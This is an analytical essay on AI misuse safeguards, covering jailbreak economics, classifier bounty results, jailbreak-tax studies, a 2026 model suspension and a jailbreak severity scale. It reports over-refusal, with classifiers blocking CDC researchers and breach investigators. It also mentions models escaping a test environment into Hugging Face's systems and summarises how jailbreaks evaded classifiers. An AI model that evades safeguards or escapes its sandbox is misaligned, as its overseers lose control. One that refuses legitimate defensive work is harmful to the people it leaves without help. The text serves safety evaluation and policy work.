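Attackers' persistence may be the most neglected input. If half of the remaining attackers give up every 300 days instead of every 30, a model whose safeguards delay attackers by 150 days adds 116 expected deaths a year instead of seven. Delay works well against people who are easily discouraged, but they are probably not the people most likely to carry out a massacre.

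The baseline causes a different problem, because Clymer and colleagues count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. Suppose an open-weight model cuts the project from 300 days to 120. The expected toll without the new model is then about 62 deaths a year. A new model with safeguards that make the project take 150 days adds no risk, because attackers will use the open one. Every developer except the first could pass this test while the expected toll stayed at about 62 deaths a year.

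### Why a beginner needs breadth

A jailbreak that works on most questions may still be useless to a non-expert. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's reasons for focusing on universal jailbreaks. Non-experts can't check scientific claims, so they need a model that is reliably right. They also need specific, detailed answers to the great majority of their questions, since they could get stuck at any step of a complicated process.

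Suppose a project needs 20 answers, and two jailbreaks each work on 75% of requests in a test. The first always fails on a random quarter of questions, however often the attacker asks, so the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The second fails at random a quarter of the time on any question, so the attacker can repeat failed questions and get all 20 answers in about 27 attempts on average. Both would score about the same on a test that tries each request once, but on the curves that Clymer and colleagues use, the first would level off at around 15 answers and the second would soon reach 20.

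An attacker can fill gaps by combining jailbreaks. If each jailbreak independently fails on a quarter of the questions, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.3% with one jailbreak, 28% with two and 73% with three. The missing answers may also be in a textbook or available from a weaker model. A jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's threshold for "universal", 75% of requests, could therefore provide anything from little help to a nearly complete guide, depending on which requests fail and what else the attacker has.

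None of this protects against an expert who is stuck on one step. That person needs a single answer and can tell whether it is right. There are far fewer such people, but each starts with a much better chance of success. We learn little about the risk they pose from a test for universal jailbreaks.

### What Anthropic's classifiers withstood

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples it generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer as it is produced and can stop it partway.

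Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (the 90% range is about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in roughly full detail.

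That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The evidence for its strength came from automated tests, in which it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. So in 2025 the system practical enough to use was not the one that had survived thousands of hours of human effort.

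Further testing broke the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare it with two possible successors. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight target questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by the red team | Queries per vulnerability |
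|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |

The apparent halving of the rate could be due to chance. If the first two systems were equally strong, the second would still have two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

Four of the jailbreaks against the 2025 design got every question answered in at least half the detail, and they took 27 hours on average to find. How much protection this gives depends almost entirely on how quickly the developer patches. In the invented example, suppose a novice needs three answers a day for 60 days. If one jailbreak lasts for the whole project, finding it takes three or four working days, and expected deaths fall only from 250 a year to 231. If the developer patches each jailbreak within a day,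 the attacker needs 60 of them, which takes 1,620 hours, or about 200 working days, and expected deaths fall to about two a year.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, and even buys them on the black market when a novice could afford them. But the developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, so one that the classifiers miss and its finder keeps private could last for months. Real novices would presumably take longer than 27 hours to find their first jailbreak, though once it was patched, they might find a second much sooner by changing it slightly.

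The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% in the earlier paper, and had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that got all eight answers in full detail. Nobody found one for the two-stage version during its bounty either, but experts working outside the bounty used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

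Even a low refusal rate can heavily burden a few people. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refused requests come disproportionately from biologists. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of obstructing health researchers.

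In 2025, OpenAI's biology bounties offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got past all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions, but only $10,000 for getting past all ten with several jailbreaks. A tester who expects a one in ten chance of winning $25,000 can justify only 25 hours of work at $100 an hour, which is less than the average time it took to break Anthropic's 2025 design. So an unclaimed prize of this size is only weak evidence that a jailbreak would be hard to find.

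### How good the answers are

Safeguards might also protect people by making a jailbroken model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The researchers made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, jailbroke the models, and checked whether their answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak removes. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while one cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%, even though it got past the refusals nearly every time.

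Those were older models, mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, and five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with no limit on its thinking, lost 7.7% and still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. One reason to take this conclusion seriously is that it makes their own employer's safety arguments harder to sustain.

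Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and those that do tend to reduce the model's accuracy more. The exception is the automated attack that UK AISI announced in February 2026. It evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With only 25 prompts, these percentages are rough, but they show that a capable attacker can evade the classifiers and still get good answers. A novice probably couldn't run such an attack but could use its results if somebody leaked or sold them.

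A small jailbreak tax can still matter over a long project. If an unjailbroken model gets each of 20 answers right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right 36% of the time. A tax of 7.7% lowers that to 7%, and a tax of 2%, the figure for UK AISI's attack on Opus 4.6, lowers it to 24%. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that one error ruins the project. An attacker who notices a failed step can go back and ask again, but beginners are the least able to find out which step was wrong.

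Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more when the model does the work itself. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. All their other tests used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure.

### High success rates and unmeasured uplift

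In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Constantin's account of the story has "Attack success rates hit 88%" in its headline. That figure matches the highest rate in the study that Conley and Chang published in May. That rate was for one version of Grok and covered many kinds of request, including profanity and hate speech, so it isn't a success rate for biological weapons.

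The May study can't provide such a rate either. Conley and Chang made about five multi-turn attacks per model in most categories, too few to draw conclusions about a single model. Across all 15 models, the success rate ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder.

A jailbreak that worked on 88% of questions about biological weapons would show that the safeguards are weak. But it might not raise an attacker's chance of success at all if a search engine gives the same answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety tests should directly measure uplift over conventional tools.

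In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say their models' outputs reflect public information and don't enable real harm, and experts say an attack would still take considerable expertise. But The Decoder reports that some OpenAI employees said some users had received step-by-step guides that a high-school biology student could follow. Both accounts could be accurate, because a guide can be easy to follow and still leave out skills that people learn only through lab work.

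Trials with people have produced different results for planning and laboratory work. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

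The two groups differed by only one person, four against five, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6, which would be a serious concern. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

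In the expected-harm formula, the middle estimate gives a modest increase for one task and a larger one for a sequence of tasks. If AI makes each of five necessary and independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 5.4 times as likely to succeed. If AI helps with only four of the steps, the factor is 3.8. If the attacker can't do the fifth step at all, the project fails however much AI helps with the others.

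### What developers count as sufficient

UK AISI's guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues follow, has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, tests them, keeps testing them after release as attackers adapt, and uses the results to argue that the requirement has been met. The guidance leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

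Developers mostly state their own standards in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for a safety case showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". A developer can make that case by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability or, once it has the ability, that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's classifier research treats preventing universal jailbreaks as the main goal, and since February 2026 the company's scaling policy has provided for public risk reports.

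A developer can't tell from any of these phrases whether 27 hours per jailbreak is enough. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer translate each verbal risk level into a number, such as expected deaths per year, before testing begins. That would at least make it harder to decide what "tolerably low" means after seeing the results.

The requirements also depend on how dangerous the developer says the model is. OpenAI warned that its next models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons (Nolan, 2025). It then rated GPT-5 as high-risk. According to the Wall Street Journal, it lowered the rating a few months later, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. A lower rating can be correct, since a first rating may be deliberately cautious. Because a developer that can change the rating can also change which safeguards it needs, outsiders need to see the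 evidence for both the rating and the safeguards.

### Can anyone estimate probabilities this small?

One objection to these estimates is that the numbers are made up, and multiplying three guesses together doesn't make the result more reliable. Goldstein and Sastry observe in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether worries about malicious use misjudge its likelihood and severity. Experience can't settle the matter either. If the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the annual chance is 1.0%, the ten-year figure is still 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore barely help us distinguish between GovAI's two scenarios.

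Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They propose choosing pessimistic values for the parameters, though they admit that too much pessimism raises false alarms and burdens developers unnecessarily.

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate of the harm. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, its classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of them, and each wrong refusal costs the user $1, for a total of about $180 million a year. If the classifiers prevent 90% of the $100 billion in harm in GovAI's scenario, they are worth having unless that harm estimate is about 500 times too high. At the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%, the estimate would have to be about 65 times too high. People who disagree widely about the danger can still agree that the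 newer classifiers are worth their cost, as long as attackers can't switch to another model.

The objection is stronger when a developer is deciding how much more protection to add. If a developer could cut the share of attackers who get help from 1% to 0.1% by doubling wrong refusals, then on GovAI's figures this would prevent $900 million of expected harm a year and cost $180 million. The cost would exceed the benefit if the estimate of harm were more than five times too high, and nobody can claim to know the risk that precisely.

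## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 and the severity scale that followed

In June 2026 US officials had to decide within days how much a single jailbreak mattered, without an agreed way to measure it. Their decision took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Anthropic and its partners then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which covers only some of the terms in the attacker's calculation.

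### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners.

UK AISI had already been testing Fable. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies wrote on release day that his team had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it also sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

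The warning that led to the suspension came from Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials on Thursday, June 11, after Amazon's researchers got Fable to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to block. On Friday, according to a source close to Anthropic, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

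That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US or working at Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

On June 26 the government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

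### Conflicting accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift.

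Officials made a much more serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That would have been a large uplift, since Mythos-class models can write exploits that few others can. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything and says officials gave no details in their first call.

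Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis.

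Outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says the test used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws the researchers had planted. She describes the technique as ordinary code repair, followed by manual work to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

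UK AISI's result was a stronger reason to worry about Fable 5 than Amazon's report, because UK AISI's jailbreak produced malicious answers and was becoming more general. But press accounts attribute the order to Amazon's warning, and nobody has shown that UK AISI's work played a part.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, blames the lack of a standing process. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try the same tasks on other models. That last step would have been the most useful in June, because officials could have found out before issuing the order whether Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

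The government has since become more involved in releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a critic of the order, warned that it could make developers less open with the government about their models. If developers reported less, officials would have even less information next time.

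### Four axes and five levels

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes, most of which correspond roughly to terms in the break-even formula.

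| Axis | What raises the score | Closest term in the attacker's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes the attacker further beyond existing tools | Uplift over the next-best alternative |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on more kinds of task or target | *n*, the usable outputs from one technique |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and fewer retries | *c*/*p*, the cost of a usable output |
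| Discoverability | The technique is easier to obtain | *F*, the cost of finding it, and the number of people who have it |

Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, and a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower on it than one that speeds up experts. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, and is scored as if the attacker already knows the technique, because discoverability covers the work of obtaining it.

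A technique scores zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, and zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

If capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the developer can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes each of them worse.

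*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples at both ends of the severity scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because any tutorial contains it.

The ban on lowering a level prevents a developer from arguing the total down afterwards, but a developer that wants a low rating can still score capability gain as zero at the start. That score requires a comparison with every tool an attacker might have, and the developer makes the comparison itself. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, the evaluator would stop at capability gain and record CJS-0. On the officials' account, the jailbreak would score highly on capability gain and probably on breadth. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute in June,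 but both sides would have known what to test.

### Log4Shell at two points in time

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a free logging program that a huge number of other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

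The attacker's costs lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the jailbreak costs $200 in all, and that in 2021 an expert would have needed 100 hours at $100 an hour to find the flaw unaided. The jailbreak would have saved the attacker $9,800 then. Today a free scanner finds the flaw, so an attacker who pays for the jailbreak loses $200.

A zero here describes the jailbreak and not the flaw. Log4Shell can still do great damage on any server whose owner hasn't fixed it.

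A new model can also move the baseline. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a September report for Anthropic, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

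A jailbreak on a closed model now adds little capability if it only produces exploits that GLM-5.3 can already write. Such jailbreaks therefore drop towards CJS-0 even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. The same thing happened in the biological weapons calculation, where one unguarded model made every later model look harmless by comparison. This is acceptable if a developer is using the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government using it to track the total danger would see scores fall while attacks became easier.

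### Missing factors

The scale has no axis for the value of the target. A jailbreak that helps people break into small shops' websites could get the same scores as one that helps them break into payment systems. Anthropic deals with this partly by using its discretion. It also promises its fastest response to jailbreaks that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but that response would start only after the attack had begun.

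The scale also leaves out the number of people who want to attack. Discoverability indicates how many people could get the technique, not how many would want to use it. Thousands of criminals would use a working exploit for a popular browser, but very few people want to sabotage a water plant, and most of them aren't after money. The chance of a ban isn't included either, and the jailbreak's expected duration can raise the severity level but not lower it.

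CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no real equivalent on Anthropic's scale, measures whether the jailbreak works only for one question, for a whole conversation, or for a long task that an agent carries out alone.

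Depth matters a great deal for intrusions. If a jailbreak works on 90% of steps and each step is independent, an agent gets through a 30-step intrusion without a refusal only 4% of the time. It was therefore significant that UK AISI's jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps. An evaluator could count depth under ease of weaponization, but the draft doesn't require it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with three systems used in software security. CVSS, the model for Anthropic's scale, rates how severe a software flaw is. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Defenders need more than a severity rating because attackers never use most published flaws. A severity score for jailbreaks probably needs to be supplemented too, and the closest substitute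 for EPSS would be data on which jailbreaks turn up in banned accounts and attackers' logs.

### Adding scores for factors that multiply

Expected harm is a product. If twice as many people have a jailbreak and each does three times as much damage, the harm is six times as large. Adding the scores therefore looks like a mistake, but it isn't one if the scores are logarithms, because

log(*A* × *B*) = log *A* + log *B*

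If each extra point multiplies harm by five on every axis, adding points is the same as multiplying the factors. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic in spirit, so adding points is reasonable in principle. But it gives the wrong result if a point multiplies harm by more on one axis than on another.

The table compares two jailbreaks with the same total score on a hypothetical scale where each axis runs from 0 to 4. The last two columns give their harm relative to a jailbreak that scores zero on every axis.

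| | Capability gain | Other three axes | Total | Harm if every point means ×5 | Harm if a point means ×10 for capability gain and ×3 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level but awkward | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 78,125 | 270,000 |
| Modest but convenient | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 78,125 | 7,290 |

With equal steps, the two are equally bad. With unequal steps, the first is 37 times worse and gets the same rating. I suspect—

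though nobody has measured it—that unequal steps are closer to the truth, since the gap between helping a novice and speeding up an expert is surely larger than the gap between three tries and one.

On a logarithmic scale, zero points means the lowest step, not an absence of harm. That suits breadth, because a technique that works on a single vulnerability can still do damage. For capability gain, however, zero means that the attacker gains nothing, so Anthropic is right to stop scoring there. CVSS 3.1 similarly gives a flaw with no impact a score of zero, however easy it is to exploit.

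Discoverability falls in between. If only a trusted reporter knows a jailbreak, nobody can misuse it yet, but a criminal may find it independently. If there is a 5% chance of that happening before the developer blocks it, the expected harm is a twentieth of what it would be if the technique were public. With fivefold steps, dropping from four points to zero divides the harm by 625, so the total would understate the secret jailbreak's expected harm by a factor of about 30.

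No calculation of this kind can include a break-even point, because doubling the cost of an attempt may put a small-time scammer out of business but make no difference to an extortionist.

### What the safety margin costs

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in, are part of many security professionals' jobs. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include fixing code and investigating a breach.

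Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. They also block much of the third and some of the fourth as a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifiers usually reaches something harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and, according to CyberScoop, admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

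When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a false refusal loses the user only the difference between the two models' answers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi estimates that the safeguards trigger on roughly 5% of ordinary queries, but argues that the realistic alternative to Fable with these safeguards is using Opus for everything. At a 5% rate, the safeguards would take 380 days to divert as many requests from Fable as the nineteen-day suspension did.

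To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies to that one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, the new classifier prevented almost no harm directly, and its main benefit was getting the model back online.

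False refusals do the most damage when the user is defending a system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. When Hugging Face then tried to analyse data from the breach, a model refused to help. Such data is full of the attacker's commands and code, so a classifier can mistake the analysis for an attack. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware among the benign uses. An investigator can switch to another model, but setting one up takes time, and attackers in an earlier case took over a company's cloud systems in only about three hours.

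### When tighter blocking costs more than it saves

Let *q* be the share of requests that are malicious. Suppose a tighter setting blocks an extra share Δ*t* of the malicious requests and an extra share Δ*f* of the legitimate ones. If stopping a malicious request prevents harm worth *h* and each false refusal costs *k*, the tighter setting is worth having when

*q* × Δ*t* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × Δ*f* × *k*

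This is Herley's calculation for the Nigerian scammer with the roles changed. Here the developer is looking for rare attackers among many honest customers.

Suppose 100 in a million cybersecurity requests are malicious. A tighter setting stops five more of them but also blocks 10,000 more legitimate requests, at a cost of $1 each. The tighter setting is worthwhile only if the five additional malicious requests would have caused more than $2,000 of harm each, on average.

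| Assumption changed | Harm per malicious request needed to justify the tighter setting |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000 |
| A weaker model answers blocked requests, so a false refusal costs 20 cents | $400 |
| The setting stops only one more malicious request | $10,000 |
| One false refusal in 1,000 leaves a flaw unfixed, at a cost of $5,000 | $12,000 |

Security differs from most other subjects because a false refusal can lead to a successful attack, as the last row shows. Even a small chance of this matters more than the user's annoyance.

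The harm *h* must count only harm beyond what the attacker would do anyway. If another model gives the same help, *h* is zero and every false refusal is a loss. If the attacker can rephrase the request and succeed on the next try, *h* is only the harm prevented by a short delay. The weaker model that reduces the loss from false refusals also helps some attackers, which lowers *h* again.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a practical way to estimate these quantities. It rates each request on how much it contributes to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The first three ratings help estimate *h*, the fourth *k*, and the fifth *q*. The framework disregards the user's stated intent, which makes sense because many attackers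 in the Cisco logs claimed to have permission.

A developer can't tell a hired tester from an attacker by the content of their requests, because both do the same work, but it can by checking who they are. If only one request in a million from verified professionals is malicious, instead of one in 10,000, the threshold in the first row rises from $2,000 to about $200,000. The developer can then block far fewer of that group's requests without taking on much more risk.

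### How Anthropic and others have used the scale since

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, describes the four axes but doesn't give any jailbreak a number. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. Anthropic reports no evidence of such a jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks at level 3, which could still be serious on an exponential scale.

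One set of outside tests shows the importance of capability gain. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that in all 11 the model had provided only help that its policy allows. In four of them, the testers got a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, which would mean no capability gain. That expectation is weaker evidence than the side-by-side tests Anthropic ran after the Amazon report. Running the weaker model without Fable's contributions would have shown whether Anthropic was right.

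Other testers found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries, and both were dual-use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI's search in July had also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic has also changed what it blocks. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have without the source. Its policy also permits some inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Less than three months after the suspension, every user could get much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain.

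The safety margin for Fable 5.1 is still wide because the model is better at hacking, but Anthropic expects significantly fewer false refusals than Fable 5 produced at launch, though more than Opus 5 produces. In an internal test that gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per task, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic seems to have reduced the burden on defenders without making attacks noticeably easier, which is better than simply making the safeguards stricter or looser.

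In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. CVSS became useful partly because people outside the software companies can see and dispute the scores. If developers published the scores of jailbreaks they had already fixed, outsiders could check whether a zero for capability gain was justified.
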